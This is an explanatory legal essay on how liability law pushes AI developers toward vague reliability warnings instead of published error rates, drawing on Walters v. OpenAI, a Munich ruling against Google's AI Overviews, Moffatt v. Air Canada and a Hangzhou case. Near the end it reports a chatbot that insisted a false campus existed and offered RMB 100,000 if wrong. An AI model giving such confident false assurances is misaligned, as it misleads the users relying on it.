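# Legal incentives that push AI developers toward vague descriptions of system reliability

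## Reliability statements and the law that applies to them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of that text is false but reads just like the rest, and engineers call these false statements hallucinations. The companies that build these systems tell the public about the problem in some form. A reliability statement is anything a developer says about how often, where or how badly its system goes wrong.

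Users read a reliability statement to decide whether to check an answer. If something goes wrong, lawyers search the same statement for a promise that the developer broke or a warning that the user ignored. The law may push developers to write with those lawyers in mind if publishing "can make mistakes" carries less legal risk than publishing a tested error rate for a stated use.

### Where developers describe reliability

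The only reliability statement most users see is the line next to the chat box. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, recorded the version that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT carried at the time, which said it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A later version is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested on medical students. The later version replaces the broad list of subjects with an instruction.

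A link leads to the terms of use, the contract that a user accepts by using the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) does not promise that the services will be accurate or error-free. Users agree to evaluate output before they use or share it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". OpenAI also caps its liability at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever is greater. Microsoft even describes its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only" in its terms, as TechSpot reported. Most of this is disclaimer, wording meant to limit legal responsibility whether or not it also informs users.

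Advertising serves the opposite purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the launch post for a new default model in ChatGPT, reports that in internal tests the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. But a 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 200 false claims per thousand to 95, or from 20 to between nine and ten, and the second system would be much more reliable than the first.

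Developers usually give their fullest account of a model's reliability in its system card, a published report on the model's tests, limits and risks. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and counted how often it made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI cautions against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use, because these conversations are unusually prone to error. Developers can also include useful information about reliability in a system card without giving a rate. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than the earlier Mythos 5 when answering from memory, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

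### General warnings and informative disclosures

Reliability statements, wherever they appear, can be sorted by whether they would change what a sensible user does. A general warning that errors are possible would not, because it includes no rate, subject or circumstance. The clearest example of an informative disclosure, which would change the user's behavior, is an error rate for a named task with a description of the test.

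In an invented example, a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. The company that built it tested it on 1,000 questions, 800 about adults and 200 about children, and found 80 wrong answers, 16 about adults and 64 about children. The error rate, meaning the share of outputs found wrong in a defined test, is 8% overall, 2% for adults and 32% for children. The company is choosing between three ways to describe these results.

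A developer could write that its chatbot "can make mistakes", but a nurse who reads that learns nothing new. Checking every answer would be safe, but then the chatbot would save no time, and checking only the answers that look odd works poorly when wrong answers look like right ones.

The developer could write "wrong on 8% of 1,000 dose questions, mostly for children". The nurse could then look up every children's dose and spend less effort on routine adult ones. That would catch 64 of the 80 errors by checking a fifth of the answers. But the statement still omits the 32% error rate on children's doses, which might lead a ward not to use the chatbot for children at all.

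It could also write "98% accurate", but that is uninformative if the reader can't tell that the figure covers only the questions about adults. A careful nurse would ask what the figure measures, but a busy one may take it as permission to stop checking, and then about one in three children's doses would be wrong and go unchecked.

Real statements are often less clear-cut. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists kinds of error, including wrong dates, fabricated quotes and references to sources that do not exist, and advises users to verify such things. It gives no error rates. Still, a lawyer who read the page would have good reason to look up every case the chatbot cited, so it passes the test for that use, though the lawyer would have to find the page first.

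Some evidence suggests that the distinction affects behaviour. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu gave 186 medical students three deliberately ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when they also saw the on-screen warning and 15.3% when they didn't. This is weak evidence about the warning's effect, because students in both groups gave the advice little weight, which left little influence for a warning to reduce, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the wider research and also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Cues about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one experiment cited in the review, by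 Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three different kinds of task, though the review calls this evidence limited.

### Who can bring a claim

Suppose a nurse follows a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose, and the dose harms a child. The company that built the chatbot is the developer, and the hospital that uses it to serve patients is the deployer.

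Contract law enforces promises between the parties to an agreement. If the developer promised the hospital a stated error rate and the chatbot does worse, the hospital can sue. The child's parents, who agreed nothing with the developer, ordinarily cannot sue it in contract. Contract is also where disclaimers do most of their work, because parties may agree in advance to give up claims, within limits that legislatures and courts set. Developers and deployers therefore bargain over who will bear the loss. The law firm guide Spencer Fane's *Before You Launch That AI Chatbot* advises businesses to seek vendor contracts that deal with liability caps and indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. The standard wording can run the other way: under OpenAI's terms for individual users, any business that uses the service must cover OpenAI's costs when third parties sue over that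 use. (Separate terms govern its products for businesses.)

The parents would turn to tort law, which covers civil wrongs that don't depend on an agreement. Most of their options would require them to prove negligence, meaning that the developer or the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation however careful it was.

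Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as a product. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. They cite a decision that a publisher was not liable for an encyclopedia that showed a deadly mushroom as edible. The only exception they found to courts' refusal to impose strict liability for information was aeronautical charts. In May 2025, a US federal court let a wrongful-death suit proceed in which the plaintiff argues that a chatbot is a defectively designed product. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches* describes the ruling as a significant shift, though the court did not decide whether the plaintiff was right.

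Some claimants never used the system. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, that person can sue for defamation, the tort of publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. An investor who bought shares because of a false accuracy claim may have a case under securities law. Regulators can also bring enforcement proceedings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can act before anyone has suffered a loss, and the terms of use that users accept do not bind it.

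Claims over a chatbot's output face two further obstacles in the United States: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that other people created. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson expects both to hinder some claims, though he notes a Supreme Court justice's remark that Section 230 probably does not cover generative AI. Section 230 does not protect a developer's statements about reliability, because the developer wrote them, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. A claimant may therefore find it easier to sue over the company's description of its chatbot than over the chatbot's output.

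### Two views of the incentive

A reliability figure is a factual claim that can be false when made or go out of date later. A warning that a system "can make mistakes" is almost impossible to falsify, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it to a figure. The hypothesis under test starts from this difference.

Developers sometimes publish wrong figures unintentionally. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after it published the system card, because it had run the tests with a faulty configuration. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the hallucination rate in the same model's launch post, which was 4.2% at first, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about as large as the 4.2% rate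 itself.

A general warning may also help the defence. Henderson and colleagues suggest that, under a negligence standard, developers might invest in boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy, then argue that no one could reasonably have relied on a system that carried them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a US defamation case, the judge counted ChatGPT's warnings in the company's favour. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that where liability depends on what a company knew, knowledge of a particular recurring falsehood may be enough even if knowledge that the model errs in general is not. This gives developers a reason not to test for such falsehoods. In the hospital example, the parents' lawyer would first ask for the test result for children's doses.

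Lawyers' published advice is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Spencer Fane recommends a short notice beside the chat box and terms that users must accept, though the firm's checklist also covers testing and monitoring. Texas Bar Practice's *Sample Chatbot Disclaimer* (2025), a template for law firms' websites, opens by stating that the chatbot is for information only and gives no legal advice. OpenAI uses similar wording, and a commentator in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* argues that it makes malpractice claims against the company harder to bring. None of these sources shows a lawyer telling a developer to withhold an error rate. Such advice is confidential, so the hypothesis has to be tested against what courts and regulators reward and what developers publish.

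The rival view is that the law already favours informative statements, because courts and regulators punish empty warnings and unsupported claims. Henderson and colleagues provide evidence for this view too. They think a disclaimer will probably avoid liability only in narrow circumstances, because many users will dismiss it as boilerplate, and they note that OpenAI was promoting "Instant Answers" in app stores while warning that the answers might be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also think disclosure gives limited legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, and Operation AI Comply, the FTC's 2024 campaign against deceptive claims about AI.

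These examples only partly support the rival view. The FTC's campaign targeted claims that companies had made. A company can avoid such action by gathering evidence or by claiming nothing, and claiming nothing costs less. In *Moffatt*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Neither argument was that it had warned customers about errors. Showing that the law favours information would require cases in which vagueness itself hurt the developer or a published error rate protected it.

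The hypothesis requires only that general warnings be legally safer for developers than specific ones, even if they offer little protection. Whether they are safer may depend on who is suing. Parents whose child received a wrong dose have a better case if the developer knew about the danger and published only that its system "can make mistakes". An investor who complains of an outdated error rate has no case unless the developer published one.

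## Defamation: when a warning of errors protects the developer

Someone who sues over a chatbot's false accusation may never have accepted the developer's terms or seen its warnings. If so, the developer's disclaimers do not bind them. A warning can still help the developer indirectly, by changing how a court sees the developer or the person who read the accusation.

The elements of defamation differ somewhat between US states. The radio host Mark Walters set out Georgia's version in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in his suit against OpenAI. A claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false and defamatory statement about them to someone else without a legal privilege, that the defendant was at least negligent, and that the statement caused harm. The law presumes harm for some accusations, including those of crime.

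Warnings are relevant to two of these elements. Courts ask whether a reasonable reader would understand the words as describing actual facts, and a developer can argue that a reader who expects errors would not understand them that way. The developer can also contest fault by arguing that warning its users was part of taking reasonable care.

Public figures face a harder test on fault. They must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A warning could help either side, because it shows both that the developer was open about errors and that it knew about them.

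### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a new lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had already seen its press release about the case, and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years.

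OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described two conversations. In the first, Riehl pasted passages from the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In the second, he pasted only a web link, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents.

Later in that second conversation, ChatGPT described a lawsuit anyway, but this time Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, was suing Walters for defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. It described Walters as a former treasurer and chief financial officer who had falsified bank statements, and it generated the full text of a complaint. There was no such case, and Walters had never held either post. Riehl spoke to Gottlieb and knew within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

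Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, ending the case without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She rejected the claim on the meaning of the words, on fault and on damages, each of which was enough to defeat it.

The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the judge's reasoning at length in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it". Riehl had received "flat-out fictional" answers before, as well as repeated warnings. She also held that the accusation had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

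On negligence, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. His lawyer argued that releasing the system was itself careless because it "makes up random false statements about others", ABA Journal reported. Judge Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, under which a developer running a language model would owe compensation for every false accusation, however much care it took.

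She also found that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice. She wrote that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the output "would probably be false", a passage the Delaware judge Adams (2026) later quoted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She relied on OpenAI's expert, whom Walters did not rebut, in finding that the company made industry-leading efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them.

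The damages claim failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. Walters conceded that the accusation had not harmed him, which ruled out actual damages and defeated the presumption of harm. Judge Cason also held that Walters would have needed to prove actual malice to rely on that presumption. He could not claim punitive damages because he had not first requested a retraction, as Georgia law required.

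### How much the warnings contributed

OpenAI would have won on damages even without its warnings. The warnings mattered to the other grounds, but only together with facts that few future defendants will have. Riehl had the document that disproved the chatbot's accusation, which most people who read such an accusation do not. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), attributes the result to the disclaimers together with Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. The test is also tied to Riehl, because its wording, as quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), refers to a reasonable reader in the journalist's position.

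The parties disputed even whether Riehl disbelieved the statements. Walters quoted testimony in which Riehl called them "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". On summary judgment a court must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so another judge might have left the question to a jury.

OpenAI also relied on the model's training cutoff. The version Riehl used had limited information about events after 2021, so it could not have had any about a lawsuit from 2023. But a cutoff affects how a reader understands an answer only if the reader knows about it, and Walters argued that OpenAI had not shown that Riehl did. He added that the date of the real lawsuit was irrelevant, because ChatGPT had invented a different one.

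Some of the warnings were more specific than the line beneath the text box. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the judge also noted that Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT stating that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued. A sensible user who read those messages would distrust any summary of the linked document, so they count as an informative disclosure, though they give no error rate. Riehl testified that he did not believe the part about internet access, because ChatGPT had convincingly suggested otherwise. Since the judge weighed these messages together with the general warning, the case does not establish that the general warning alone would have been enough.

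A published error rate might have served OpenAI better or worse than its general warning, depending on the figure. Suppose OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's summaries of lawsuits and found 3% wrong when users pasted in the text and 90% wrong when they pasted only a link. Seeing those two figures would have given Riehl an excellent reason to ignore the accusation. But suppose most users in the test pasted in the text, so OpenAI published a single overall rate of 5%. A reader who knows that 95% of summaries are right has some reason to believe the one on the screen, which the warning "can make mistakes" does not provide. For this part of a defamation defence, publishing a low error rate may therefore be worse than publishing none, even though a low rate is the kind a developer would most like to publish.

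The effect on actual malice is the opposite. A company that knows 5% of summaries are wrong does not know that any particular one is, so the overall figure would have helped Walters little. The 90% figure would have helped him much more, because it would mean that an answer of this kind "would probably be false". He could also have cited it as evidence that OpenAI was careless to let the model answer. The disclosure most useful to Riehl would therefore have strengthened OpenAI's argument about the reader but weakened its argument about fault, unless the company had also stopped the model from summarising links it could not open.

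AEI's commentary argues that the outcome encourages companies to disclose problems with their products, and it does encourage them to disclose that problems exist. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, credits the company's "great effort to warn users" as part of the argument that it was not negligent. But OpenAI won without publishing an error rate, so the ruling gives other developers no reason to publish one.

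OpenAI's warnings did not spare it a long lawsuit. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case go ahead without giving reasons. OpenAI then had to go through discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence and question witnesses, and won almost two years after Walters sued. Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. He thinks the claim was too weak for the ruling to be very instructive, though he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are over.

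### The argument that admitting doubt is no defence

Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, had rejected that idea when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he accepts that AI companies should probably post warnings but denies that these rule out liability for libel. Users may be able to waive their own right to sue over errors, but not the rights of other people whom the output defames.

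His main argument is that defamation law has long held people responsible for accusations that they admit may be wrong. Suppose a newspaper reports that its research reveals a named man to be a child molester. It would still be liable if it added that the report might be inaccurate, and a general front-page notice about occasional errors would protect it even less. Someone who repeats a slander is liable even if they call it a rumour. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, applies the same rule even to a person who says they don't believe the accusation they are repeating.

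Volokh also argues that courts would not have needed to create narrow privileges if admitting doubt were enough to avoid liability. Some courts protect accurate, even-handed reporting of serious charges that a responsible and prominent organisation makes against a public figure. People may also pass on certain rumours to those they have a special duty to protect, such as a friend whose employee may be a thief.

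He does think a disclaimer may work if it says that the output asserts no fact, because a statement that obviously asserts no fact, such as fiction or parody, is not defamatory. AI companies could call their output fiction, but that would be bad for business. They instead promote its general reliability while acknowledging some risk of error. Microsoft's "entertainment" wording for Copilot comes close to a fiction label, but few people will have the terms of use open when they read an answer.

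Walters made a similar argument in Georgia. He compared ChatGPT to a "neighborhood gossip" who passes on a story while admitting it may be untrue. He also tried to use the warnings as proof of actual malice, arguing that a company that keeps telling users its system invents things must know it is spreading falsehoods. He cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

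The malice argument deserved to fail. Knowing that a system sometimes makes errors is different from knowing where it makes them, and if a warning proved malice, developers would be safest giving no warning.

The gossip comparison is harder to answer. Judge Cason reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have accepted the accusation without trying to verify it. But people verify claims that they think might be true. Readers of a novel don't check whether an embezzlement in it really happened. Riehl did check with Gottlieb, which suggests that he took the output as a doubtful accusation against a real person, much as people take gossip.

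The disagreement is over what a warning has to achieve. If it only has to make readers doubt the statement, "can make mistakes" may be enough for those who take it seriously. If it has to make them see that the output asserts no fact, a general warning will almost never be enough, and neither will an ordinary error rate. A message that the model has not read the document and will invent any summary could be enough. So even on Volokh's strict view, a developer can benefit from disclosing a specific failure, though it gains little from publishing an average error rate.

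### The Munich judgment

In 2026, German judges considered a version of the warning defence in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes for some searches. That January, someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the company to scams and dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scheme, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and advised readers on what to do. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publisher.

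On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the preliminary injunction the publisher and its subsidiary had requested (case 26 O 869/26). Google must stop making the listed claims in such overviews and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The claimants did not need to prove fault to get this order, so OpenAI's argument in Georgia that it had taken great care would have been irrelevant, and a warning could matter only in deciding what the overview said and whose statement it was.

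Google argued that it was only showing information from other people's websites. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it arranged and evaluated the search results in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages contained.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could check the overview against its links and generally knew that they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. In paragraph 43 of its judgment, the court accepted that this might be true but held that people who make a false statement normally remain liable even if further research would reveal the error. German courts already apply that rule to magazine covers and online teasers if a hurried reader can take a complete message from them without opening the article.

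The court treated the overview in the same way. It made sense by itself and gave no sign that its content might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone regarded overviews as unreliable and had to follow every link. The same difficulty arises with any chatbot sold as a way to save time.

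Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quoted a Google spokesperson who responded that the company invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". This statement gives no accuracy rate, and it encourages users to trust the answers, although Google's lawyers had told the court that users do not trust them. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor reported it.

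The judgment leaves open what a better warning would have achieved. The page had an "AI overview" label and, beside it, a menu leading to further explanations, but neither persuaded the court that readers had a reason to doubt the overview. Google could argue in a later case that a prominent warning inside the overview would give them one. It would still have to answer the objection that a speaker is liable for a statement even when others can check it. A general warning on every overview would also not help readers decide which ones to check, and if they checked them all, the overviews would lose the usefulness that the court mentioned.

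A specific warning is more likely to protect the developer. If the overview had included a note that the law firm's article was about companies with different names, it would have contradicted the accusation instead of only casting doubt on it. Google later did roughly this in its overviews, warning readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Disclosing a low error rate, however, would make the accusation more believable, as in the Georgia example.

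The publisher had also complained to Google about the false claims, by letter and email, on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form. The publisher then used the form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In paragraph 45 the court considered whether a duty to check an overview should begin only when someone complains. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Google wanted the narrower duty that Germany's highest civil court gave search engines in 2018, which is limited to obvious violations of the law. The Munich court refused because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, while Google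 could compare its own overview with those pages without asking anyone.

The court also reasoned, in paragraph 46, that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites for the accusation, because they had not made it. If Google had to act only when a falsehood was obvious, the victims of less obvious falsehoods would have no one to sue.

### Complaints about particular errors

Volokh expects American courts to analyse such a case in much the same way, though he thinks a preliminary injunction would be harder to get. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he argues that a complaint can expose an AI company to liability even where the claimant must prove actual malice. If the company learns that its software regularly produces a specific false statement about someone and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it, a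 court could find that it published a knowing or reckless falsehood. A general warning would not answer that argument, because the company would know about the particular error.

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, is making this argument against Google in Delaware. He first complained publicly in December 2023, after Bard linked him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters he sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

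His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after all of those complaints. They include accusations of sexual assault, convictions he never had, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a story that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of them is true.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed. This standard is low even by American standards, and *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with Volokh, describes Delaware's rules on this as unusually permissive, so the refusal is weak evidence of who will win.

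Google argued that no reasonable person who had seen its warnings would rely on the output, and that the warnings were inconsistent with malice. Adams decided neither point, because Google had not put the warnings in evidence and Starbuck's complaint did not mention them. The court would need to know what the warnings said, how prominent they were, and whether they reached the people looking up Starbuck. A developer that relies on a warning may therefore have to prove who saw it, which is easier for a line beneath every chat box than for a help page or a system card.

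Adams also gave *Walters* little weight. Judge Cason had ruled after discovery showed what Riehl saw and knew, and no such evidence existed yet in Delaware. Delaware law, moreover, does not require proof that the reader believed the accusation. Google therefore could not rely on the part of the Georgia ruling that was based on Riehl's disbelief, even if it later proved that every reader was equally sceptical.

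The complaints may matter more to the outcome than the warnings. Adams held that the 2025 letters could support a finding of actual malice, since they might show that the people responsible for Google's AI were told of the same false statements and did nothing. None of that is established, and Adams had not seen the letters. Starbuck will have to prove that particular people at Google, rather than the company in general, knew of the falsehoods or were reckless about them. His other evidence looks weaker because it relies partly on a chatbot's "admission" that Google deliberately built it to damage people like him, and he accuses the same chatbot of inventing things. Adams declined to disregard the admission before discovery.

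Notice also weakens the incentive that Henderson and colleagues identified, to avoid testing for recurring falsehoods. Anyone who finds such a falsehood can write to the company, which may then have the knowledge it avoided by not testing. Publishing an overall error rate is less risky because the rate does not show what Google's system is saying about Starbuck, so it would add little to his case for actual malice.

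A warning may protect a developer less when the plaintiff is a private business. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a claim in Google's AI Overviews that the state's attorney general had sued the contractor. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the government had never sued Wolf River, and former customers said they had cancelled their contracts after seeing the claim on Google.

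The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) gives one example from Wolf River's complaint. In March 2025 a customer gave up a $150,000 contract, although Wolf River's chief executive had said the claims were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. It does not appear to be a public figure, so it would ordinarily have to prove only negligence. Volokh considers its case considerably stronger than earlier ones for that reason and because it has evidence of financial loss.

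No ruling in the case has yet dealt with warnings or notice. On 9 January 2026, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. If the customers did cancel for the reason they gave, Google will struggle to argue that readers knew not to believe an overview, and it will have no equivalent of Riehl to cite. The state court may then have to decide whether a general warning to users counts as reasonable care towards a company that loses business when users ignore the warning.

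## Wrong answers to customers: misrepresentation and contract terms

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer has usually read the answer and perhaps a warning beside it, whereas the people in the defamation cases had often seen neither. A warning can therefore be a direct defense to the customer's claim, at least if the customer had a fair chance to see it.

Such a customer can sue in tort for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. If the company broke a promise, the customer can also sue for breach of contract.

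### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day, Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's answer that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket.

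The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated the opposite, that it would not consider requests after travel was complete. Moffatt did not read the linked page, according to the law firm Lerners. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

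Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to C$5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on written submissions and applied a five-part test from the Supreme Court of Canada. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

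Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt. Disclaimers have long affected whether such a duty exists. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords first accepted that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss, but the defendant, a bank, won because it had given a reference for a client's finances "without responsibility". Legislatures have since restricted such wording in consumer dealings. Wong writes that English law has not settled whether a chatbot's owner owes its customers a duty of care, but he thinks the leading cases support one.

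Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not defend the chatbot's answer as true. Rivers called the liability argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The finding of negligence rests on very little evidence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Sookman (2024), in a blog post also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggests that the airline could have described the chatbot's training and testing and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. Test records might have helped the airline even if it had never published them. A warning would have helped less, because Rivers described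 a duty to take care that the information was accurate, and a warning does not make information more accurate.

A warning would have mattered most to the question of reliance. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to know that "one section of Air Canada's webpage is accurate, and another is not".

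A notice beside the chatbot could have given Moffatt that reason. If it had read "can make mistakes", the airline could have argued that relying on the answer was unreasonable, although Rivers might have objected that customers would still have had to check everything themselves. With a notice that read "this chat cannot confirm refund rules; the bereavement page applies", Moffatt would have known which source to believe, and the airline would probably have won. This second notice is informative even though it contains no number. Publishing a low error rate would have hurt the airline on this point, as in the Georgia example.

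On the last element, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Rivers set damages at C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The airline also raised a contractual defence based on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage. It described the relevant terms but did not supply them, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. The tribunal had no disclaimer about the chatbot before it, so *Moffatt* does not show whether one would have worked.

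Lawyers around the world have cited the decision, but it carries less weight than that suggests. The tribunal is not a court, and its decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada was a deployer answering for its own fare policy, so the case doesn't settle what the developer of a general-purpose chatbot owes its users. The chatbot may not have been AI in the current sense. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that it gave scripted replies to keywords, and Sookman later added a report that its makers had not used AI.

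### What lawyers told their clients

Cassels, a Canadian law firm, wrote that Air Canada's failure to disclaim the chatbot's accuracy was "a key factor" in the result. Rivers's reasons do not mention any such failure. A disclaimer might well have helped, but that is the firm's own inference from the case. Cassels advises businesses to limit their liability for chatbot answers by contract wherever consumer law allows, and otherwise to pass a reasonable share of the risk to their suppliers.

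This is better evidence for the incentive than a template disclaimer, because it shows lawyers recommending protective wording in response to a company's legal defeat. Their advice varies, though. Business Law Today recommends warning consumers about "any limitations" and also training the system to give accurate results. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) recommends verifying and updating what the chatbot tells people, since a link to the real policy will not make up for a wrong summary of it.

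Cassels and Thompson do not discuss whether companies should tell customers how often a chatbot is wrong. A lawyer reading *Moffatt* has little reason to raise the subject. The decision suggests that a company should check its chatbot's answers and perhaps disclaim them, and it can do both without publishing an error rate.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has gone further and treated general warnings as part of what a careful developer does. On 29 June 2025 a man used a chatbot app to look up a university's admissions information. According to Huanqiu's *全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026), he was the older brother of an applicant. The app generated false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, its reply stated that the campus existed and offered RMB 100,000 (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. After he pasted in the university's own admissions information,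 the app's next answer acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He sued for RMB 9,999 and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and cites the court's notice of 29 December. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026, but the title of the December notice already describes the judgment as in effect. The court had not released the judgment when the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers wrote, so the details come from official summaries.

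The court first held that the RMB 100,000 offer did not bind the company. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an account in the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, lists the court's reasons. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as anyone's agent. The company had not used the model to convey its own offer or shown any wish to be bound by what the model generated. Ordinary social and commercial practice also did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.

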